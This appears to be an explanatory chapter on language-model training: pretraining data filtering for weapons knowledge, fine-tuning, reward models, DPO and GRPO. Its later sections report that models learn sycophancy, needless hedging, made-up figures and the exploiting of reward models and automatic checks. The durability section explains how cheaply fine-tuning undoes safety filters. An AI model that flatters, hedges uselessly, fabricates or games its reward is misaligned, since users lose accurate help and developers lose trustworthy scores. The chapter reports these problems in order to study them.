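| Filter | Documents removed in pretraining | Documents removed in mid-training | Hazardous questions, choosing from a list | Hazardous questions, each answer rated separately | Average on general tests |
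|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list in both stages | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added in mid-training | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models lost most of their measurable knowledge of the subject but hardly any general ability. They still scored well above chance on multiple-choice questions, possibly because some wrong answers are easy to spot without knowing any biology. The team had already removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone.

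The term list caught 98 percent of hazardous documents in a mixed test set, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Its entries include "inactivated vaccine" and "immunosuppressive therapies", so the stricter filter probably removed a lot of ordinary medical text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to risk removing too much rather than too little. They also took WMDP's boundary between acceptable and hazardous knowledge as given. A developer filtering training data for a commercial model would have to draw that boundary itself, and would need domain experts most for that task.

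Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, ran a similar study at Anthropic that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They lacked labelled documents for comparing classifiers, so their own model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote some. A version of Claude that doesn't refuse requests produced the harmful examples by answering WMDP questions, and Claude produced the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions.

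The team compared six methods on these documents. The best method, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet written rules about what counts as harmful, reached an F1 score of 0.96. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Running Claude over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the team used a much smaller model for the full scan. That model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94.

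The small model filtered better alone than with Claude as a second check. With Claude added, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones in their test. A set of real documents labelled by specialists might have exposed the problem before training.

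Filtering the data with the small model lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chance is 25 percent, so this removed a third of the trained model's advantage over guessing. Scores for general knowledge, code and prose didn't drop significantly. The result is encouraging but modest, since the model trained on unfiltered data scored less than nine points above chance.

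Bengio and colleagues list high costs, filtering errors and lower data quality as the main obstacles to this kind of filtering. The cost looks manageable, given the figure from *Deep Ignorance*. Errors are harder to avoid, and two later methods try to limit the harm they do. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, so a useful document could stay in the corpus without its hazardous passages. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate knowledge of a subject in a separate part of the network, which developers can then delete. In a test on Wikipedia's biology articles, this method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, and mislabelled documents affected it less.

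Rathi and Radford couldn't train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, had about the same loss on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both methods worked better as the models grew.

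The experiment also shows how much of a model's medical knowledge comes from people who never worked for an AI developer. Rathi and Radford gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same chat training, then asked them health questions that the public often searches for. Answers from the token-filtered models were about ten times less correct, and these models scored close to chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams.

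### How long the removal lasts

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo most safeguards that developers add after pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, covering 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier safeguards.

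Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. When the prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the team fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract.

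Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behavior. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out harmful web text to make models behave more safely. When O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project, the filtered ones weren't consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. O'Brien's team suspects that models can learn rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests from almost any text, while precise scientific knowledge comes from few documents.

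A more recent paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), estimated the cost of reversing a filter. The researchers studied models that train on protein sequences instead of text, and removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The models got worse at tasks involving viruses, with the largest models losing the most, and stayed about as good at everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, which for the largest model cost between 47 and 79 dollars in processor time. By the same calculation, undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than 100 dollars for someone who already had suitable text to train on.

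Finding that text may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and that a collection of truly dangerous material would probably require rarer expertise. The protein study doesn't test this argument, because the missing sequences came from a standard research database. Researchers also don't yet know how good such a collection would have to be to restore what a filter removed.

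## Fine-tuning on written answers and ranked answers

Developers turn a base model into an assistant with the same kind of fine-tuning that can undo a filter. They train it on answers to imitate and on records of which answers a judge preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI combined the two to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. Later projects built on this method, although other models have since largely replaced the people who wrote and ranked the answers.

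### Training on the answer alone

The training software joins the prompt and the answer into a single text, with special markers to show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model reads the whole text, but the software applies the next-token loss only to the answer. Otherwise, some of the training would teach the model to write patients' questions. The answer also ends with a marker, so the model learns when to stop.

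During training, the model always continues an answer that the pharmacist wrote, but in use it continues its own. If it wrongly opens with "Yes, ibuprofen is fine", no demonstration covers what should come next, and the rest of the reply will probably build on the mistake. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, attribute such compounding errors to the difference between the situations a model trains on and those its own output creates.

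The same survey explains how supervised fine-tuning can count as a special case of reinforcement learning. Its gradient is the one that reinforcement learning would give with this reward:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } y \text{ is the demonstration} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An equally good answer in different words receives no reward. The reward is also largest when the model assigns the demonstration a low probability, so unlikely demonstrations change the parameters the most. Jiang and colleagues describe one correction, which multiplies each token's loss by the probability that the model gave the token.

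The loss is a less reliable guide here than in pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues made 16 training passes over their demonstrations. The loss on held-out demonstrations started to rise after the first pass, which normally means a model is memorising its examples, but people rated the answers more highly after further passes. Ettinger and colleagues, who had far more data, made two passes.

### A pharmacist writes a demonstration

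Suppose a data company sends the warfarin question to a hospital pharmacist. The details are invented, but the steps are typical of this kind of work.

She first reads the project's instructions, which set the length and tone and explain when an answer should send people to a doctor. Then she opens a prescribing reference and her hospital's guideline on blood thinners. She already knows that ibuprofen and warfarin interact, but she wants to check the current wording and the exceptions. Ibuprofen irritates the stomach lining and makes platelets less sticky, while warfarin slows clotting in a different way. The guideline advises against the combination unless a prescriber has weighed the risk.

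She spends most of her effort deciding what this patient needs. The question is yes-or-no, so her first sentence should answer it. Someone who asks about ibuprofen is probably in pain, so she suggests paracetamol and adds that regular use of it can affect clotting tests. People often ask such questions after taking a tablet, so she lists the signs of bleeding. She leaves out the usual advice to take ibuprofen with food, because food does not make the combination safe. That advice appears on many packets, and a careful writer without medical training might well include it.

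A second pharmacist reviews the draft, in which the writer tells the patient to avoid "ibuprofen and similar drugs, including aspirin". The reviewer objects that some heart patients take low-dose aspirin with warfarin on a cardiologist's orders and could be harmed if they stopped. The writer limits the warning to ibuprofen. An editor then checks the format and saves the prompt and answer, along with the date of the guideline because medical advice changes.

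The finished answer might be about 85 words, or roughly 110 tokens, and could easily take half an hour to write. Leaving out the food advice and the line about aspirin took the most professional knowledge, but a reader of the final text couldn't tell that the writer had considered either.

### Ranked answers and the reward model

Preference data takes less work for the pharmacist to produce. A model writes several replies to the question, and she ranks them from best to worst. She might put the reply with the paracetamol warning first, one that only says "ask your doctor" second, and one that recommends taking ibuprofen with food last.

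Developers can use these rankings to train a reward model. Ouyang and colleagues started with a fine-tuned language model and replaced its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. The model reads a prompt with an answer and returns a score. The scores have no fixed meaning at first. Training gives them one through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

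$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that the pharmacist chooses A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to her choice. It is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if she chose A and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if she chose B. Each training step pushes the score of her choice up and the other score down, and the push weakens as the model gives her choice a higher probability.

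The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability as 2 and 1. Developers can therefore set the zero point anywhere. OpenAI's team shifted the scores so that its contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

A judge who ranks K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. These comparisons overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model began to memorise them within a single pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons from one prompt together.

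A reward model gives each answer a single score, which it learns to do from records of which answers won. The pharmacist may have marked one reply down for a dangerous omission, and another judge may have marked a different one down for its tone, but those records don't include the reasons. The model has to infer them from many examples, and it can infer the wrong ones.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting

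In reinforcement learning, the reward model can score the language model's answers, so people don't need to. InstructGPT's developers used about 31,000 prompts without human labels at this stage.

The reward model is only trustworthy on answers like those its judges saw. Left to chase the score, a language model may find odd text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from its starting point:

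$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

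InstructGPT's β was 0.02. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and the new model gives each of them 1.5 times the probability that the frozen copy does. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole answer is 100 × ln 1.5, or about 40.5, so the penalty is 0.02 × 40.5, or 0.81 points. A change that large is worthwhile only if the answer scores at least 0.81 points higher than what the model could get without changing.

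The penalty is less common when an automatic check produces the score. Ettinger and colleagues removed it from the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, where most of the scores came from such checks, and saw no sign that the model had started to exploit the checks.

### DPO, which omits the reward model

This procedure requires keeping several large models in memory and generating new answers throughout training. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues published a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model directly on the ranked pairs.

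It starts from a fact about the objective above. For any reward, the model that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, the best model takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies up the answers with high rewards. Solving for the reward gives

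$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. That leaves a loss that depends on nothing but the two language models and the pair, with y_w as the preferred answer, y_l as the other, and σ as the same S-shaped function that turned a difference of 1 into 0.73:

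$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln \sigma\!\left( \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training has raised the log-probability of the pharmacist's preferred answer by 4 and lowered that of the other answer by 6. The two changes differ by 10, and multiplying by β gives 1. The formula then gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31, the same as if a reward model had scored the answers 2 and 1.

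DPO is simpler to run, but in its usual form the model learns only from answer pairs collected beforehand. Zhao and colleagues class it with supervised fine-tuning because both train on answers that came from outside the model. If the model starts making a new kind of mistake during training, the pairs won't include examples of it. The loss also depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers, so it can fall while the good answer becomes less likely, as long as the bad answer's likelihood falls faster.

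### InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. For the training data, they wrote some of the prompts, wrote answers and ranked answers from models. The rest of the prompts came from customers who used an early version of InstructGPT on OpenAI's online test page.

The contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts in the supervised dataset. The reward model's dataset had 33,207 prompts, each with four to nine ranked answers, and four-fifths of these prompts came from customers. All 31,144 prompts for reinforcement learning came from customers.

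These are small numbers, and the contractors' answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts they had written themselves and 88 for customers' prompts. The demonstrations, including those held back for checking, total about 620,000 tokens, or roughly 470,000 words. One person could type that in about 260 hours at 30 words a minute, the speed Kandpal and Raffel assumed when they estimated the cost of pretraining data.

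Fine-tuning also took little computing compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the largest model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, which together is less than 2 percent of the pretraining total.

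Raters preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the tuned one 85 percent of the time. Putting example answers in the untuned model's prompt narrowed the gap, but raters still preferred the tuned model 71 percent of the time.

Raters had similar preferences in two further checks on whether some of this advantage came from the test itself. The original raters worked on the same project as the people who had produced the training data, so the team also used a separate group who had written none of it. The test prompts came from customers who were already using a tuned model, so the team also had raters judge answers to prompts that customers had sent to the ordinary GPT-3.

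But a preferred answer isn't necessarily better informed. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size. The larger tuned models did better than untuned models of their size.

Another comparison helps show why purpose-made data is worth paying for. OpenAI's researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two compilations of public datasets that academics had built for tasks such as classification and reading comprehension. Both models performed slightly worse than the one tuned only on the contractors' roughly 13,000 demonstrations, and raters preferred the full InstructGPT to each of them nearly four times out of five. The public datasets concentrated on tasks that are easy to score, whereas about 57 percent of customers' prompts asked for open-ended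 writing or brainstorming.

### Three years later, models write the answers

The Olmo 3 project released two main kinds of model. One writes out long reasoning before it answers, and the other, Olmo 3 Instruct, answers directly. Olmo 3 Instruct is more like InstructGPT.

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with an answer to imitate | 12,725 | 2,152,112 |
| Who wrote the answers | About 40 contractors | Mostly other models |
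| Prompts with ranked answers | 33,207, with 4 to 9 answers each | 259,922, with a better and a worse answer each |
| Who decided which was better | The contractors | A model, or a rule based on model size |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 171,950 |
| Where the scores came from | A reward model | Mostly automatic checks |

The supervised dataset is about 170 times as large as InstructGPT's. Its largest parts include 311,000 reasoning problems whose answers a program can check, 228,000 examples of using software tools, and 302,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The published breakdown sorts the data by where the prompts came from, so it doesn't give an exact count of answers that people wrote. OpenAssistant and Aya, two collections that relied on volunteers, supply 107,000 of the prompts, about 5 percent. Another 90,000 come from FLAN,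 whose answers were often derived from labels in academic datasets.

Elsewhere in the dataset, the team replaced old answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team had DeepSeek R1 write new answers even to the volunteers' prompts. As a result, humans wrote only a small minority of the answers used for the direct version and almost none of those used for the reasoning version.

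The preference data resembles a pharmacist's ranking of replies even less. For about half of the pairs, the answer labelled better came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, and the one labelled worse came from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion parameters. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that a model 50 times larger would usually write the better answer, so nobody compared the two. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 judged a set of answers, in which the team deliberately included weak ones.

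They had learned to do this after updating an older pipeline with a better judge and better models. The results did not improve at first, probably because all the answers were now good and the pairs had little contrast. Performance rose after they picked the worst answer in each set as the rejected one.

In a test on a reasoning model, the contrast between good and bad answers mattered more than the good answers themselves. Further supervised training on Qwen3-32B's answers lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, because the model had already learned from better examples. DPO on the same answers, each paired with a bad one, raised the score to 72.9.

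*K2-Horizon* (2026), a newer open project, relies on models in much the same way. It used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 to invent most of the tasks for supervised fine-tuning and to carry them out. For three of the six models in the family, it also reversed the usual order and ran supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

Cost is one reason for the change. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports that human annotation costs orders of magnitude more per example than annotation by a model. People still made some of the judgements in Olmo 3, but they did so when choosing which version to release. The researchers read answers from candidate versions in what they called a "vibe test", and their impressions influenced the choice.

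### When the job needs an expert

A general annotator can do much of this work well. Anyone who reads carefully can tell whether a reply answers the question, keeps to two paragraphs when asked, or insults the user. OpenAI tested for similar skills when it screened its contractors. It measured how well candidates recognised sensitive content, how closely their rankings matched the researchers', and how they handled delicate prompts, but it did not test knowledge of medicine or law. That was reasonable, because more than half of the prompts were requests for stories, ideas and other open-ended writing.

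Ouyang and colleagues note in a footnote that they generally told their contractors to skip answers they lacked the expertise to evaluate. This kept guesses out of the data but left the least data on the hardest subjects. A reward model built this way would have been trained on few expert rankings of medical answers, but it would still have given every medical answer a score.

One way to judge whether a comparison needs an expert is to ask whether a careful outsider, with time and a search engine, would choose the same answer as a professional. For the warfarin question, the outsider would probably reject DaveT's reply. They would find it harder to choose between two polite, well-organised replies if one recommended taking the tablets with food and the other mentioned that paracetamol can affect clotting tests. Much of what they find online will support the food advice. Experts are most needed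 when a bad answer looks as good as a correct one, and models have become very good at writing answers that look correct.

OpenAI's guidelines for its final evaluations let raters favour an answer that was much more helpful but slightly less truthful, except in high-stakes fields such as medical or legal advice. To apply this rule, a rater must be able to recognise when an answer is slightly less truthful.

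Experts also help by writing the guidelines that others follow. A pharmacist could specify that any answer about warfarin and painkillers must mention bleeding, and a general annotator could then check hundreds of replies for it. This works only for points that somebody thought of in advance, so it would not have caught the sentence about aspirin.

### Why judging usually costs less than writing

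The pharmacist needed half an hour and a reviewer to write one answer. She might rank four replies in ten minutes, because the models have already written them and she can stop reading a reply once she finds a dangerous error. Ranking also lets her pass on knowledge she would find hard to put into words. Many doctors can recognise a good explanation more easily than they can write one.

But each judgement contains much less information than a demonstration, which supplies a target for every one of its tokens. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, and a full ranking of four gives at most 4.6 bits, since there are 24 possible orders. Rankings are also limited by what the model can already write. If all four replies omit the warning about paracetamol, ranking them won't add it, but a pharmacist who writes or corrects an answer can include it.

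Ranking answers saves less time over writing them when the work is long and technical. Checking a 40-page contract for a missing clause can take a lawyer nearly as long as drafting it from a template, and a subtle error in a proof can take longer to find than the proof took to write. In these cases, many projects have experts correct a model's draft. The corrected version serves as a demonstration, and it also forms a preference pair with the original because it is presumably better.

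### How it goes wrong, and how that shows

A model can learn to sound like an expert without learning what the expert knows. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its reply was nonsense in the tone of a cautious specialist: there was no clear answer but many theories, and "some experts" believed that a sock helps the brain leave its altered state. The team suspected that too few training prompts had contained a false premise.

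To spot this, developers compare judges' ratings with scores on tests whose answers can be verified. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, DPO raised the score on AlpacaEval, where a model judges chat replies, from 21.8 to 43.3. Mathematics scores also rose sharply, so the gains weren't only in style. But scores on two of the three coding tests fell slightly, and someone who looked only at AlpacaEval would have assumed that coding had improved. Some researchers think that supervised fine-tuning changes little except style, partly because the LIMA experiment produced a good assistant from just 1,000 examples.

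Demonstrations can also encourage a model to make false statements, even when every demonstration is true. Suppose the pharmacist quotes a bleeding rate from an obscure trial that the base model never learned about. The model gives those digits a low probability, so training on them changes its parameters a lot. After enough passes it may repeat the figure correctly, but it may also learn to give precise figures whether or not it has reliable ones. It could then invent a number when asked about a different drug. A team can test for this by asking about obscure or made-up drugs, where the right response is to admit ignorance, and checking whether confident answers become more common as training goes on. The team can also check whether the base model knows a fact before putting it into a demonstration, or include the source in the prompt so that the model learns to read the figure instead of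 recalling it. On tasks where the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

Forgetting is easier to detect, as long as somebody reruns the old tests. After reinforcement learning, InstructGPT got worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for drifting, but it lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data into each step worked better, with eight pretraining examples for every attempt in reinforcement learning. This reduced the declines on every test, though the model still did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation.

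Specialised data can have a similar effect within supervised fine-tuning. In a small trial for the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added examples of following precise instructions to a base mixture. The score for following instructions rose from 35.7 to 70.4, while one coding score fell from 35.4 to 25.0. A developer who adds legal demonstrations therefore has to check the model's other skills as well as its legal answers.

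Models also pick up raters' habits. InstructGPT's researchers told the contractors rating its answers to reward those that admitted uncertainty. Asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that the outcome couldn't be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that raters had favoured hedging and that the reward model had learned this preference. In medicine such a habit can be hard to notice, because "ask your doctor" sounds responsible even when the patient needs to be told not to take a drug.

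Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or praise them at the expense of accuracy, can arise in the same way. A rater who already believes that a single ibuprofen tablet is harmless will find a reply that agrees more sensible than one that disagrees. Repeated over thousands of comparisons, this teaches a reward model to score agreement highly. A simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask the same question twice, once plainly and once with a mistaken opinion attached, such as "I'm fairly sure one tablet is fine", and see whether the advice changes.

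Models can become sycophantic even without human raters. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages and found that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophantic agreement than training on pairs that simply treated the large Qwen model's answer as better than the small one's. A plausible explanation is that the large Qwen model also agrees with users more often, and DPO copies that difference along with the useful ones.

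Length certainly got into the data this way. Large models write longer answers than small ones, and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the preferred answer in a pair is usually the longer one. As a model trains on such pairs, its answers get steadily longer on average. The Olmo 3 team dropped chat pairs in which the two answers differed in length by more than 100 tokens. The resulting model was more concise but scored lower on mathematics, where long answers help. The researchers still preferred it when they read its replies, and after reinforcement learning it was also the stronger model.

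## Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Reward models and model judges can score long or agreeable answers above correct ones. For some tasks, a program can check the result instead, by comparing an answer with a known one or by running code against tests. The score from such a check is called a verifiable reward.

No program can reliably decide whether a reply to the patient on warfarin is good, but a pharmacist could write a different question that has one right answer. Suppose a child weighs 18 kg and needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, and the medicine contains 120 mg per 5 ml. The dose is 270 mg, or 11.25 ml. A program can look for that number at the end of the model's answer and score the answer 1 if it is there and 0 if it isn't.

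### Attempt, score and update

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks repeats a short loop. The model attempts the same task several times, a program scores each attempt, and gradient steps adjust the model's weights using the scores. The attempts differ because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

An attempt at a coding task can take hundreds of actions. The model works in an environment that contains a copy of a software project, and a program called a harness passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The tests run when the model stops.

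To decide which attempts count as better, DeepSeek and Xiaomi both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in 2024. It compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. In its original form, the advantage of attempt i, meaning how much better or worse it did than the group, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is the score and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the group's scores are. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each pass gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or −0.58.

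Apart from some safeguards, the update then moves the parameters in this direction:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} A_i \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

The inner sum is the direction in which supervised fine-tuning would move the model to imitate attempt i. GRPO multiplies this direction by the attempt's advantage, so a negative advantage moves the model away from the attempt.

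*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) and *MiMo-V2.6* both describe a version that subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The division makes the most difference when passes or failures are rare:

| Attempts that pass, out of 16 | Original GRPO: each pass / each failure | Without the division: each pass / each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no passes / 0 | no passes / 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +0.94 / −0.06 |
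| 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 15 | +0.26 / −3.87 | +0.06 / −0.94 |
| 16 | 0 / no failures | 0 / no failures |

One safeguard applies to attempts written by a slightly older version of the model. At the start of Xiaomi's run, the software left a token out of the update if its probability had changed by more than a factor of five since the older version wrote the attempt.

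### Tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard

When all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the model. Xiaomi's software discards such groups, but only after the company has spent the computing time to generate them. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, the chance that 16 attempts include at least one pass is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15 percent. If it solves the task 25 percent of the time, the chance that the group includes both passes and failures is 99 percent.

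A good task also stops being useful once the model has learned to solve it. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from the programming tool company Cursor, describes a model that learned to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so Cursor kept selecting and creating harder ones as the run went on. To create a task, Cursor has a model delete a feature from a working project. The model being trained must then rebuild the feature, and the project's existing tests check the result.

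Developers can give partial credit for tasks that are too hard. Xia and colleagues (2025) collected 130,000 checkable problems in mathematics and programming for MiMo-7B, an early Xiaomi model. They took the difficulty of the tests into account when scoring code, so that the model would receive a useful signal more often.

### One score for a long attempt

A passage of 130,000 tokens provides 130,000 targets in pretraining, but an attempt of the same length in reinforcement learning may yield only a single pass or fail, at most one bit of information. GRPO then applies the same advantage to every token the model wrote, including those in mistaken steps that did not affect the result.

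Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, made this criticism to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He called the method "sucking supervision through a straw". He argued that a person who solved a problem would work out afterwards which parts of the solution had helped, whereas reinforcement learning reinforces everything in a successful attempt.

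Comparing attempts removes some of this noise. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts pass, and a pointless detour appears in one of the passes and three of the failures. The detour gets one push of +1.73 and three of −0.58, which cancel out. A step that appears in a larger share of passes than of failures gets a net push upwards. The pushes on a pointless step rarely cancel exactly within a single group, so developers average over many groups.

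Karpathy also gives the main argument for the method, which is that nobody has to write a solution for the model to imitate. For the paracetamol question, the pharmacist supplies the number 11.25 and the model produces the working. The model can also find solutions that no person would have thought of. Because it trains on its own attempts, its training includes mistakes that demonstrations rarely cover. Karpathy thinks reinforcement learning is terrible but that earlier methods were much worse.

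Some developers add feedback that is more detailed than a final score. When Cursor's model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the final score, because hundreds of later actions may go well. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the error, records how the model's probabilities change, and trains the model to produce the new probabilities without the reminder.

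### DeepSeek-R1

According to Singh, reinforcement learning used to mostly shape how a model conversed, while pretraining largely determined what it could do. He dates the change to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained to reason at length before answering, and to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek published its method, so other developers could try it.

*DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, explains that researchers made R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, without any demonstrations. Surprisingly, the model learned to reason, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) suggests that it mixed languages because the base model had trained mostly on Chinese and English and R1-Zero wasn't rewarded for keeping to one language.

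DeepSeek trained the finished model, R1, by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, starting with fine-tuning on a set of demonstrations. It also added a reward for keeping to one language. R1 performed about as well as o1 on reasoning, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields.

R1 still depended heavily on pretraining. Its base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek's researchers credit this with making its attempts plausible enough for reinforcement learning to pick out the good ones. Long before capable language models existed, Karpathy worked at OpenAI on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without pretraining, the agent typed and clicked at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from.

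DeepSeek has since extended the method to more subjects. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it trained separate models for six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search, and had them write training data for a single model. It then trained that model with reinforcement learning too. DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts for tasks that involve using tools. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar approach and calls the specialised models "experts", although they are not people. The final model writes its own answers and learns to match the specialised models' probabilities token by token, which gives it far more feedback than a single score would.

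### MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro shows how large this kind of training has become. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each. The resulting 25,088 attempts contained 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, or about 110,000 to 150,000 per attempt on average. If the company had recorded only whether each attempt passed, a step would have produced at most about three kilobytes of information, roughly a page of plain text.

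About 68 percent of the tasks were in programming. The rest covered visual design, general use of software tools, cybersecurity and following information in long inputs. Not all of these have a simple pass-or-fail check.

Reinforcement learning cost Xiaomi $2.6 million. Generating the attempts took 43.8 percent, training on them took 43.5 percent, and grading them took 12.7 percent, or about $330,000. Grading was expensive because Xiaomi also had a model inspect the code and sometimes run further tests. If the 30 steps in Xiaomi's timeline were the whole run, each attempt used for training cost about $3.50.

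During the run, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, rose from 58.4 to 72.6. Xiaomi's previous model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 19.0, so most of the improvement between the two models came before this reinforcement learning began. By then the new model had been through mid-training on records of agents at work and a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

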